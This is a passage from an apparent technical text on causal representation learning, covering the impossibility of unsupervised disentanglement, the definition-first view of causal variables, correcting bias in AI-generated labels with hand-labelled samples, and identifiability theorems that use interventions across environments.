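Machine learning researchers have studied this problem under the name disentanglement. The term has no agreed definition, but a representation is usually called disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as an object's position, changes only one number in it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this.

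Their construction also works for sources that are not Gaussian. Suppose someone sets the red and green lights in the tunnel independently, each spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. An encoder that returned their sum and difference would fail a test of independence. The following encoder would pass:

1. Replace each brightness by the value with the same rank on a standard bell curve. A red setting of 0.8 becomes 0.84, and a green setting of 0.3 becomes −0.52.
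2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives 0.22 and −0.97.
3. Convert each number back to its rank, which gives 0.59 and 0.17.

| Red, green | Numbers returned by the encoder |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.59, 0.17 |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.36, 0.36 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.78, 0.34 |

Changing either light alone changes both numbers. Yet over many photographs the two numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, just like the lights' settings. A decoder, the function that turns a representation back into a picture, can undo the three steps and reproduce the photograph exactly.

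The theorem applies to two or more independent latent variables with a joint density. Infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution of these variables unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables. Causal variables are usually dependent, as stone size and treatment were in the kidney study, but the ambiguity remains because a structural causal model calculates its variables from independent noise terms, and the same transformations apply to those terms.

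### More data, larger networks and better reconstruction

Collecting more photographs gives a more accurate estimate of how often each kind of photograph occurs, but it doesn't help distinguish the true settings from the scrambled ones, because both imply exactly the same frequencies. An analyst who thought the two descriptions equally likely before seeing any photographs should still think so after seeing a million.

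A larger network does not help distinguish the correct encoder from the scrambled one, because it can represent both. Better reconstruction does not help either, because both encoders allow perfect reconstruction. A penalty on dependence between the coordinates also does not help, because both encoders produce independent coordinates.

Training still produces one particular encoder, and the design of the network and the training procedure favour some functions over others. This tendency is called inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real images may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. They ran a large experiment to test whether existing methods had such a bias.

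### The experiment with 12,000 models

The six methods in the experiment were all variants of the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. Training also keeps the distribution of these numbers close to a chosen distribution, usually independent Gaussians, which have the rotational symmetry described above. Each variant changes the training objective in a way meant to encourage disentanglement.

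Locatello and colleagues trained each method on seven data sets, at six strengths of this extra pressure and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. The images showed simple shapes, cars and other objects, and some versions added random colours, noise or a background taken from Munch's *The Scream*. The researchers knew the true factors behind each image and used them to score the models on six measures of disentanglement.

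On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets such things as a network's starting weights. A run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one because of a lucky seed.

Some models scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true factors. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels were not consistently related to disentanglement. Settings that worked well on one data set helped little on another. A model trained with them matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials when the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the measure changed too.

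These results concern methods from 2017 and 2018 on simple images, and the researchers note that other strengths might have suited some methods better. The difficulty of choosing among the trained models is more general, because the theorem would lead us to expect it if a scrambled encoder can score as well as the correct one on the training objective. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

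Researchers still accept the impossibility result. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take it as the starting point for causal representation learning, which adds causal assumptions to choose among the representations that fit the data.

### What kinds of information would help

One option is to restrict the mixing function, as linear ICA does. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that independent sources can be recovered, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, under some assumptions about a nonlinear mixing process, such as sparsity. Sparsity means roughly that each source affects only part of the recording. The tunnel's filters fit this assumption badly, since turning either one changes most of the picture. Forré describes another restriction, which requires small changes in different sources to move the recording in perpendicular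 directions. It excludes the Darmois solutions, but nobody has shown that it excludes every other incorrect solution.

Milder assumptions are sometimes good enough. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* reports approximately recovering images from a mixture whose nonlinearity its author describes as of "medium intensity". The method used regularisation, which steers the search towards simpler solutions. How well this works depends on how closely the true mixing matches those simpler solutions, and the mixed images alone are not enough to determine that.

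The order of the recordings can also help, even if nobody intervenes. Suppose there are two independent Gaussian signals, one with a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value and the other with a correlation of 0.1. Rotating them by 45 degrees still gives two signals that are uncorrelated at any one moment. But each rotated signal now has a correlation of −0.4 with the previous value of the other, whereas the true signals have none. A method that also requires independence across time can therefore reject the rotation. If both signals had the same correlation with their own past, this check could not detect the rotation.

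Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that extend this idea to nonlinear mixing. Some proofs rely on how each source depends on its past, and others rely on the sources' distributions changing between known segments of time. The impossibility results are consistent with these proofs because those results concern independent samples from one fixed distribution. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* instead uses several different recordings of the same sources.

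The most direct solution is to use labels, as Gamella and colleagues did when they trained a model on photographs of the tunnel paired with the settings for each one. Most other approaches assume that the sources do not influence one another, which is rarely true of causal variables. Interventions can help when the variables do influence one another. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that, under certain assumptions, pairs of images from before and after unknown interventions are enough to identify the variables.

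## The view that people must define the variables first

Many epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists think people should decide which quantities a causal question is about, and how to measure them, before anyone estimates an effect. On this view, an algorithm cannot make up for the lack of named variables in raw data. A causal question is about what would happen to one quantity if someone changed another, so no one can pose it until both quantities are defined.

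### Obesity and total cholesterol

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made a well-known case for precise definitions in a 2008 paper on whether obesity shortens life. They argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency because they do not specify how anyone's body mass index would change. A person could reach an index of 22 through exercise, dieting, surgery or illness, and these would probably affect survival differently, so "survival at an index of 22" would not be a single number. In his reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) takes them to be advising researchers to study things people can change, such as lifestyle or soda consumption.

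The economist John DiNardo used the diet drug Redux to make the same point, in a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *john dinardo hates freakonomics* (2008). The drug was linked to heart problems, which most experts attributed to its side effects rather than to weight loss. DiNardo thought it made more sense to discuss the effect of Redux, or of exercise, than the effect of obesity.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the problem with an invented numerical example. In the example, total cholesterol consists of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

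| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%, so the overall risk of heart disease is 48%. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could reduce the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which component changes. In passive data, the risk is 61% among people who already have a medium total.

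A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Researchers testing a drug that produced high HDL and low LDL would measure a risk of 10%, but their data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could lead to a risk of 80%.

Search algorithms can go wrong too. In the example, HDL also causes a second disease and LDL a third. These two diseases are independent of each other but both are related to total cholesterol, as they would be if both caused it. An algorithm given only the total and the diseases therefore concludes that changing the total would not affect the second disease. But raising the total by raising HDL would increase the risk of that disease from 20% to 90%. If the algorithm allows for the possibility that a change in the total is ambiguous, it returns "can't tell" instead.

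Every number that an encoder calculates from a photograph is, like total cholesterol, a function of finer quantities, so it can hide the same ambiguity. A biochemist can ask what total cholesterol is made of, but it is much harder to ask that about a coordinate of a learned representation.

### Is the demand too strict?

Pearl argues that obesity can have consequences whether or not anyone can set it directly. In a structural causal model, do(index = 22), which sets body mass index to 22, is defined even without a list of ways to achieve it. Its effect helps predict what a treatment that works only through weight would do. A strict rule against causes that nobody can manipulate would also exclude questions that epidemiologists care about, such as what effects a person's genes have.

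Another objection is that the demand for precise definitions has no natural stopping point. For example, "exercise" covers running and swimming, and running covers many speeds and distances. Defenders can answer that a definition only has to be precise enough that the remaining versions lead to roughly the same outcome.

Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of their example in which this condition holds. The risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whichever component is responsible. Setting the total to medium therefore gives a 30% risk however it is done. But the effect on another disease, which HDL causes, still depends on how the total is changed, so total cholesterol is precise enough to predict the effect on heart disease but not on this other disease.

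The critics therefore seem right that a causal variable can be useful without a specified way to change it. However, the question about total cholesterol in the original example has no single answer, and only someone who knows about HDL and LDL can see why.

### Codebooks for text

For text, the definition is a codebook. Egami and colleagues write it as a function g that turns each document into a few values, such as whether a candidate's biography mentions military service. People can apply g by hand, or a program can learn to apply it. No single g is correct for every question, but a good one should be interpretable, relevant to the theory under study and practical to apply, and its labels should match the texts they describe. These aims can conflict. For example, a researcher may be tempted to label a code "hostility" when it only detects insults, because the broader label sounds more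 important.

Researchers usually write a codebook after reading some of the documents. If they then use the same documents to estimate an effect, the estimate can be wrong even in a perfect experiment. Egami and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which four people write about politics with or without a treatment.

| Person | Topic if treated | Topic if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate morals | Taxes |
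| 2 | Candidate morals | Taxes |
| 3 | Polarisation | Immigration |
| 4 | Polarisation | Immigration |

The treatment raises the share of people who write about morals from 0 to 50%. Suppose the researcher treats two of the four people at random. If those two are persons 1 and 2, the researcher sees only responses about morals and immigration, and writes a codebook with those two categories. If they are persons 3 and 4, nobody writes about morals, so the codebook has no such category.

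There are six ways to choose two people. The estimated effect on morals is 100 points in one, 50 points in four, and zero in the one where nobody mentions the topic. With a codebook fixed in advance, the six estimates average 50, which is correct. But a researcher who writes the codebook afterwards never reports the zero, so the five reported estimates average 60.

One person's treatment can now affect how the researcher codes another person's text. This breaks the stable unit treatment value assumption, even though the four people never influence one another.

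Searching through codebooks also produces false findings. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tries 20 unrelated codes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. This can happen even when researchers aren't deliberately searching for a positive result, because revising a codebook several times is normal good practice.

Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the documents at random, by default in half. Researchers can read the first half as often as they like while they develop g. They then fix g, apply it to the other half and estimate the effect once. If they revise g after seeing those results, both problems return. The split makes the estimate less precise, because only half of the documents contribute to it.

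When the text is the treatment, a codebook must also capture everything in the text that affects the outcome, unless the effects of what it omits average out. For example, if biographies that mention military service sometimes add that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, a code for service alone would mix the effect of serving with the effect of the discharge.

### Letting a model apply the codebook

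People cannot label millions of documents or video frames by hand, so researchers increasingly have a model do it. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, divides measurement into three stages: discovering what is worth measuring, defining it, and applying the definition to every record. AI has made the last stage very cheap, but a definition does not determine which model or prompt to use. Changing either can alter the size of an estimated effect, its statistical significance and even its sign. The review cites a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies, in which a few reworded prompts could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

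Agreement between models is only limited evidence that they are right, because they learn from overlapping data and tend to make the same mistakes. If researchers defined a concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, those using different models would be studying different things, and they would have to decide with every new model whether to redo earlier work. Dell and Rambachan instead want people to write a rubric, including rulings on difficult cases, and to judge every model against it.

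Even an accurate model can produce an effect that does not exist. Suppose researchers randomly choose 10,000 of 20,000 plants and treat them with a spray, and a model decides from photographs which plants have mildew. The true rate is 30% in both groups, and the model detects every case. However, the spray leaves a pale residue that looks like mildew, so the model wrongly flags 15% of the healthy treated plants and only 5% of the healthy controls. The rates it reports are

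Control: 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 33.5%
Treated: 30% + 0.15 × 70% = 40.5%

Although the model is correct for 93% of the plants, the spray appears to raise the mildew rate by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.7 to 8.3. More photographs would narrow the interval but would not correct the error in the estimate.

Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* that if a model is wrong about a share ε of cases, the error in the estimated effect can be as large as ε divided by the share of cases in the smaller group. For the plants, this maximum is 0.07 / 0.5, or 14 percentage points. It occurs when all the mistakes are in one group and in the same direction. The error in the example is only 7 points because both groups have false positives, which partly cancel.

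### Correcting the error with a small hand-labelled sample

The researchers do not need to understand why the model makes mistakes. They can measure the mistakes and subtract them:

1. Run the model on all 20,000 photographs.
2. Choose 500 plants from each group at random.
3. Have people label these plants according to the rubric, without knowing the model's answers or, if possible, which plants were sprayed.
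4. In each group, subtract the model's rate from the human rate among the 500 plants.
5. Add this difference to the model's rate for the whole group.

| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rate, all plants | 33.5% | 40.5% |
| Human rate minus model's rate, hand-labelled plants | −3.5 points | −10.5 points |
| Corrected rate | 30% | 30% |

The differences in the middle row are averages, and any one sample would vary around them. In symbols, with f(X) for the model's label and Y for the human one, the corrected mean for a group is

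average of f(X) over all plants + average of (Y − f(X)) over the hand-labelled plants.

Statisticians have used corrections of this kind for decades. The version for model predictions became known as prediction-powered inference after a 2023 paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. It works because the labelled plants are a random sample, so the model's average error among them is an unbiased estimate of its average error in the whole group.

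The model's labels still make the estimate more precise. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the 95% interval for the effect would extend about 5.7 points either side of the estimate. Adding the model's labels reduces this to about 3.3 points, which would take nearly 3,000 human labels to match without the model. If the model had labelled at random, with even odds, the corrected estimate would still be unbiased, but its interval would extend about 8 points either side, wider than with the human labels alone.

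Researchers may want to label some records more often than others, for instance when the thing they are looking for is rare. They can do so if they know each record's probability π of selection. Every record then gets an adjusted label:

f(X) if nobody checked it
f(X) + (Y − f(X)) / π if somebody did

Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 healthy plants, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being checked by a person, and one is checked. The 19 unchecked plants keep the value 1. The checked plant gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19, so the 20 values add up to zero, the true number of diseased plants. In design-based supervised learning, a method by Naoki Egami and colleagues, researchers use adjusted labels like these in ordinary regressions.

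Every kind of record must have some chance of being selected for labelling. Dell and Rambachan warn against the common practice of labelling only documents that contain certain keywords, because the model may make different mistakes on the rest. They report that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no variable if the model is reasonably accurate. The labels must be accurate because the method treats them as correct. If the residue on the leaves also misled the labellers, some of the false effect would remain.

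### Ants grooming on video

Cadei and colleagues used ISTAnt, a real randomised experiment with ants, to test how much such errors matter. When particles stick to an ant, its nestmates groom them off. The researchers put three ants in a small container, applied one of two kinds of microparticle to one of them at random, and filmed how much the other two groomed it. They analysed 44 ten-minute videos, 24 with one kind of particle and 20 with the other. Three observers who did not know the treatments marked when grooming started and stopped. The researchers treated the effect calculated from these annotations as the correct answer.

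The researchers then pretended to have annotations for only some of the videos. They trained 6,480 classifiers on top of six existing image models to recognise grooming in single frames, and used the predictions to estimate the effect. They measured each classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on frames with grooming and on frames without it. Even classifiers that scored above 95% could give estimates that were wrong by as much as 50% in either direction. Above about 90%, balanced accuracy no longer indicated which classifiers would give a good estimate.

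With few annotations, the errors were also centred closer to zero when the annotated videos were chosen at random than when they all came from one filming session or one position under the camera. For the single-session case, the researchers used 1,000 labelled frames from the other sessions to choose a classifier in two ways. The classifier that was most accurate on those frames underestimated the effect by 18%, while the one with the smallest error in the effect on them underestimated it by 11%.

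Rounding a classifier's probabilities can distort the estimated effect. A classifier gives each frame a probability of grooming, which many programs round to a yes or no by default. If the probability were 0.4 in every control frame and 0.6 in every treated frame, the effect would be 20 points before rounding and 100 points after. The distortion was smaller in a simulation by Cadei and colleagues, where rounding turned an effect of 22 points into one of 26. Rounding also increased the average error on the ant videos.

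These results strengthen the case for checking models against human labels, although they do not show that models are useless for this work. Many of the classifiers came close to the experts' answer, but accuracy alone is not enough to identify which ones.

### Labels from a different experiment

Sometimes nobody can label a random sample of the data under study. A person looking at a satellite image of nighttime lights cannot see how much a household consumes, and a survey team may be unable to reach the region. Researchers then have to use labels from other data and assume that some property of that data also holds for the data they are studying.

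Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025) tried this with the ants in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*. They filmed a similar experiment with different treatments, lighting and containers, and annotated its 44 half-hour videos. They then trained classifiers to estimate the ISTAnt effect without any ISTAnt labels. According to the human annotations, that effect is about 20 seconds of grooming per video.

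The predictions provably give the correct effect if their errors average to zero within every combination of treatment and the adjustment covariates. The mildew model fails this condition because its average error is 3.5 points in one group and 10.5 in the other. A classifier can fail it by learning shortcuts. For example, if the ants in one container rarely groom in the training videos, a classifier may learn to recognise the pen marks on the floor beside that container and predict little grooming there in later videos too.

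Their training method weights some videos more than others so that the treatment and the filming conditions no longer help to predict grooming. They tested it with five image models and counted an estimate as correct if its confidence interval overlapped sufficiently with the one from human annotations. It succeeded with all five. Ordinary training consistently underestimated or missed the effect, and two existing methods for handling changed conditions only sometimes succeeded.

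This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of similar experiments at one institute. In tests on artificial images, the method greatly reduced the error when its assumptions held, but a large error remained when they did not. Cadei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the key condition on a new experiment without labelling some of its data.

Dell and Rambachan describe two assumptions researchers could make instead, which can give different answers. Suppose 30% of plants in one region have mildew, and the model flags all of them as well as 5% of the healthy plants. In a new region, it flags 52.5% of plants.

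- If its error rates are the same in both regions, the true rate in the new region is (52.5 − 5) / 95 = 50%.
- If the share of flagged plants that really have mildew is the same, the true rate is 52.5% × 30 / 33.5 = 47%.

Stable error rates are more plausible when the thing of interest physically produces the signal, as when burning crops produce smoke that a satellite detects. The other assumption may suit a model that forecasts an outcome, such as a poverty score based on phone records. Choosing between them requires knowing what the variable is and how it relates to the recording, which is another advantage of defining it first.

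### What nobody thought to name

When people define the variables first, an analysis cannot find effects on anything they did not think to include. The annotators of the ant videos marked grooming. If one kind of particle also made the nestmates walk more slowly, even a perfect estimate of its effect on grooming would miss this, though the slower walking would be visible in every video.

Algorithms can help people notice such things. Dell and Rambachan describe a study in which a model used defendants' mug shots to predict whether judges would detain them before trial. Known facial features explained only part of what the model had detected. A further procedure helped identify two new features, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", which were also confirmed on photographs not used in the search. Language models can propose variables too. People who hold the definition-first view can accept such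 help, as long as someone then defines the proposed variable and measures it in new data. But this requirement still excludes any pattern that a model can use but nobody can put into words.

Omitting a variable matters most when treatment is not random. If surgeons chose an operation for kidney stones based on both stone size and the patient's frailty, hand-labelling more scans for stone size would correct a model's mistakes about the stones but would not remove the confounding by frailty.

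## The view that the variables can be recovered from data gathered under different conditions

Infinitely many sets of variables fit passive photographs of the light tunnel, because each set has to explain only one distribution. Researchers in causal representation learning therefore gather data in several environments, which are conditions where some of the mechanisms that produce the recordings differ. A proposed set of variables must then explain the data from every environment with the same encoder and most mechanisms unchanged. Under suitable assumptions, only the true variables can do this, although their order and scale remain undetermined.

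### The model

The model has two parts in the general form that von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues use in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023). A structural causal model with independent noise terms produces the latent variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and a mixing function turns them into the recording:

x = g(z)

The function g is smooth and invertible, and it is the same in every environment. Only the mechanisms of z may differ. In environment e, the density of the latent variables is a product with one factor per mechanism:

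pᵉ(z) = Πᵢ pᵉ(zᵢ | direct causes of zᵢ)

An intervention replaces some of these factors. The analyst knows how many latent variables there are, but does not know g or the graph, or which factors the intervention replaced.

Real recordings can violate the assumptions about g. If someone replaces the camera between two sessions, g differs between them. If one object hides another, different scenes produce the same picture, so g has no inverse.

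The aim is to recover the graph and the latent variables, up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that nothing more can be recovered from interventional data. For example, an analyst who recovers the logarithm of a lamp's brightness can describe every intervention on the brightness as an intervention on the logarithm. Because the scale of each variable is arbitrary, the analyst cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention in physical units. The analyst can still recover the strength of each arrow if it is measured by how much the joint distribution would change without that arrow.

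### Changes in few mechanisms

Data from different environments help only if the environments have something in common. Schölkopf and colleagues propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few causal mechanisms. In their example, the distribution of weather station altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries.

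| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations at high altitude | 30% | 60% |
| Share of high stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Share of low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all stations that are cold | 41% | 62% |
| Share of cold stations that are high | 66% | 87% |
| Share of mild stations that are high | 5% | 16% |

The first three rows describe each country from cause to effect, and only one figure differs between countries. The last three rows give the same information from effect to cause, and all three figures differ. This asymmetry helps to find which variable causes which when the variables are given. It can also help to find the variables in raw data, because a set that mixes up the true variables would usually need many mechanisms to change at once.

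The hypothesis describes what usually happens, but some changes are not sparse. A change of season, for instance, can alter the light, the temperature and people's behaviour together. The theorems, however, assume exact conditions, such as one changed mechanism per environment.

### Why the unknown mixing function cancels

Imagine that x has as many entries as z. The density of a recording is then the density of the latent values behind it, multiplied by a factor for how much g stretches or compresses the space around them:

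pᵉ(x) = pᵉ(z) · |det J(x)|, where z = g⁻¹(x)

J is the matrix of derivatives of g⁻¹. A picture with more pixels than latent variables needs a slightly different factor, but that factor also depends only on g. Since g is the same in both environments, the factor disappears when the analyst compares environment 1 with environment 0:

log p¹(x) − log p⁰(x) = Σᵢ [log p¹(zᵢ | causes of zᵢ) − log p⁰(zᵢ | causes of zᵢ)]

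If the mechanism of z₃ is the only one that changed, every term in the sum is zero except the one for z₃, which depends only on z₃ and its direct causes. The analyst can still calculate the left side from the recordings without knowing g or z.

One way to estimate this log-ratio is to train a classifier to tell which environment a photograph came from. If each environment supplies the same number of photographs, the ideal classifier's log-odds equal the log-ratio. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues use comparisons of this kind in both their proof and their learning algorithm in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023). Yi, Lu and colleagues trace several other proofs in the field to the same log-ratios in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026).

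### Recovering two hidden variables

Take two latent variables with z₁ := U₁ and z₂ := z₁ + U₂, where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst has pictures x = g(z₁, z₂) from three environments:

- In environment 0, nobody intervenes.
- In environment 1, someone raises the mean of z₁ from 0 to 1.
- In environment 2, someone draws z₂ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the value of z₁.

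The change in environment 2 is a perfect intervention, one that removes the influence of a variable's causes but may leave the variable random. Comparing each intervention with environment 0 gives two log-ratios:

r₁ = z₁ − ½
r₂ = ½z₁² − z₁z₂

| True z₁, z₂ | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2, 2 | 1.5 | −2 |

The first two pictures may look nothing alike, but they have the same r₁ because they have the same z₁. The analyst can therefore use r₁ as the first recovered variable. It differs from z₁ only in its zero point.

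The second log-ratio mixes the two variables, because z₁ causes z₂ in environment 0. The analyst can separate them with Darmois's ranking construction. The analyst chooses any other number w that, together with r₁, determines the picture, then replaces w with its rank among the pictures from environment 2 that have the same r₁. With r₁ fixed, w either always rises or always falls as z₂ rises, so the rank of w is the rank of z₂, counted from the bottom or from the top. Because z₂ has the same distribution for every value of z₁ in environment 2, this rank depends on z₂ alone.

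For the pictures in the table, the ranks are 0.50, 0.98 and 0.98. The second and third pictures correctly get the same rank, because z₂ is 2 in both. With passive data, this construction gave a different answer for every starting point. Here it gives the right answer because the analyst knows that z₂ did not depend on z₁ in one of the environments.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a general version for two variables with almost any mechanisms. They require the log-ratio to change wherever the intervened variable changes, as it does when the mean of a Gaussian shifts. Much of their proof deals with the case where an analyst mistakes the environment that changed z₁ for the one that changed z₂. A wrong set of variables could then fit all three environments, but only if the original and altered mechanisms happened to match in a special way, which the theorem rules out by assumption.

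### What goes wrong without enough interventions

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a small example in which one intervention is missing. A latent cause C affects a latent variable E through E := −C + U, and C and U are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The analyst records two weighted sums:

X₁ = 2C − 2E
X₂ = −C + 2E

In a second environment, the variance of C falls to ¼. Replacing E by −C + U gives

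X₁ = 4C − 2U
X₂ = −3C + 2U

These equations describe two independent hidden variables, C and U, with no arrow between them. They fit the data from both environments perfectly, so the analyst cannot tell whether the second variable is E or U. A perfect intervention on E, which sets E without regard to C, would settle the question. U, calculated as E + C, would then depend on C, and the model without an arrow would not account for that dependence.

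For linear models, Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with data from before any intervention, is enough to recover the variables. They also show that, in the worst case, an intervention on every latent variable is necessary.

An imperfect intervention, which leaves some influence from the causes in place, may be less informative. If someone only increased the noise in E, the rival model would account for this with an increase in the variance of U. Even when imperfect interventions alter the influence of the causes, Buchholz and colleagues can recover only which variables come before which in the graph. For example, they could learn that A affects B and B affects C, but not whether A also affects C directly.

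### One or two interventions per variable

Most of the theorems from 2022 to 2025 assume that there are separate samples from each environment and that only one variable is changed at a time. They differ mainly in what they assume about g and the causal relations.

In the linear case, Squires and colleagues compare the inverses of the covariance matrices from different environments. If the intervened variable has no causes, the difference between two of these inverses has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. Otherwise it has rank 2. Linear mixing does not change the rank, so the analyst can tell from the recorded data which interventions acted on variables without causes. The analyst can recover those variables first and then work towards their effects.

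*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) keeps the linear mixing but allows many kinds of nonlinear causal relation. Its method uses the score, which lists the slope of the log density in the direction of each latent variable. In a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, an intervention on z₂ changes the slopes for z₁ and z₂ but not the slope for z₃. A wrong transformation tends to spread the change over more coordinates, so the method looks for the transformation under which the fewest coordinates of the score change across environments.

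Other papers relax the assumption of linear mixing instead. A 2023 paper by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues covers polynomial mixing functions when each intervention sets a variable to a fixed value. Buchholz and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible mixing function, but require the latent variables to follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. The log-ratios are then quadratic functions of the latent variables. This leaves only a linear ambiguity, which the methods for linear mixing can resolve.

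Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not assume a particular form for the mixing or the causal relations, but for more than two variables they need two different perfect interventions on each one. The log-ratio between these two environments does not depend on the variable's causes. If one environment draws z₂ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the other from a Gaussian with mean 1, both with variance 1, the log-ratio is z₂ − ½. The analyst can get such a log-ratio for each variable, provided they know which two environments intervene on the same variable.

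They conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough here too. The difficulty is that there are n! − 1 wrong ways to match environments to n variables, or 119 for five variables.

All these results need at least as many recorded quantities as latent variables. The 2024 paper *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* drops this requirement for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. One perfect intervention per latent variable still determines the graph and all the coefficients, which is like working out how three loudspeakers influence one another from two microphones. Covariances alone are not enough for this. The two microphone readings at a single moment also don't determine the three loudspeaker signals at that moment.

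### Labels, pairs, views and time

Some other theorems use side information, such as the time or place of each recording. In a 2020 paper, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that a form of variational autoencoder can use such labels to recover hidden sources. In a simple version that Yi and colleagues discuss, the log-ratio of the data's probability densities under two labels is a weighted sum of the latent variables plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, one comparison might give 2z₁ + z₂ and another z₁ − z₂. The analyst knows these sums but not the weights, so they can recover the variables only up to a linear mixture.

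Changes in variance can remove this ambiguity if the variables are independent under each label. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 under the first label, and the second label raises the variance of z₁ to 4. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two numbers that are uncorrelated under the first label but have a covariance of −1.5 under the second, so the analyst can reject the rotation. However, this method requires that the variables not influence one another once the label is known, so there is no causal graph among them to discover.

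Brehmer and colleagues instead use pairs of pictures that show the same case before and after an unknown intervention. In the two-variable example, a case might start with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1.5, so the noise in z₂ is 0.5. If someone sets z₁ to 3, z₂ becomes 3.5, but its noise remains 0.5. Each intervention on a single variable therefore changes exactly one of the noise values that the analyst can calculate from the pair.

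The proof compares two models that fit the pairs equally well. The pairs from each type of intervention form a separate surface, so the analyst can match the interventions in one model with those in the other. A perfect intervention draws a new value for a variable that does not depend on the earlier state. A translation between the two models' variables must preserve this independence, which is possible only if it translates each variable separately.

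The theorem requires the other noise terms to stay the same between the two pictures. A video of someone pressing a switch may come close to this. A laboratory that destroys a cell to measure it cannot produce such a pair, which is why Squires and colleagues consider separate samples more realistic for biology.

Several simultaneous views of a scene can help recover the variables even if nobody intervenes. Two cameras might both record the colour of the tunnel's lamp, while each records only one of the filters. An encoder can be trained to extract information that takes the same value in both views. It must also keep as much of that information as possible, or it could meet the requirement by always returning zero. This recovers the three colour settings together, but it does not separate red from green. Adding a third sensor that shares only the red light with the cameras would separate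 them.

With time series, the analyst can compare how a system changes from one moment to the next with and without an intervention. Variables that the intervention didn't target follow their usual dynamics given the previous moment. CITRIS, a method that Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2022, uses sequences with labels showing which variables were targeted. It assumes that causes take at least one time step to act, which wouldn't hold for a light that reacts within a single video frame. A 2023 follow-up extended the approach to immediate effects.

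| Data | Main assumptions | What the analyst recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with labels such as time or place | The variables are independent under each label, and their distributions vary enough between labels | Each variable, without a graph |
| Pairs from before and after unknown interventions | Perfect interventions on one variable at a time, with all other noise unchanged | Each variable and the graph |
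| One environment per variable, and one without interventions | Perfect interventions, with limits on the mixing or the causal relations | Each variable and the graph |
| Two matched environments per variable | Perfect interventions that differ enough from each other | Each variable and the graph |
| Several views of the same scene | The views share some variables | The shared variables as a group |
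| Time series with labelled interventions | Effects take at least one time step | The targeted variables, separated from the rest |

Some data need none of these additions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) studies yes-or-no latent variables, such as whether a student has mastered a skill, when each recorded answer depends on only a few of them. Under mild conditions, a single passive data set then determines which skills each question tests and the distribution of the skills, though not their names. It also determines the graph between the skills, as far as independence tests can. The impossibility results for passive data do not rule this out, because rotating a pair of yes-or-no variables by 30 degrees does not produce another pair of yes-or-no variables.

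### What stays the same

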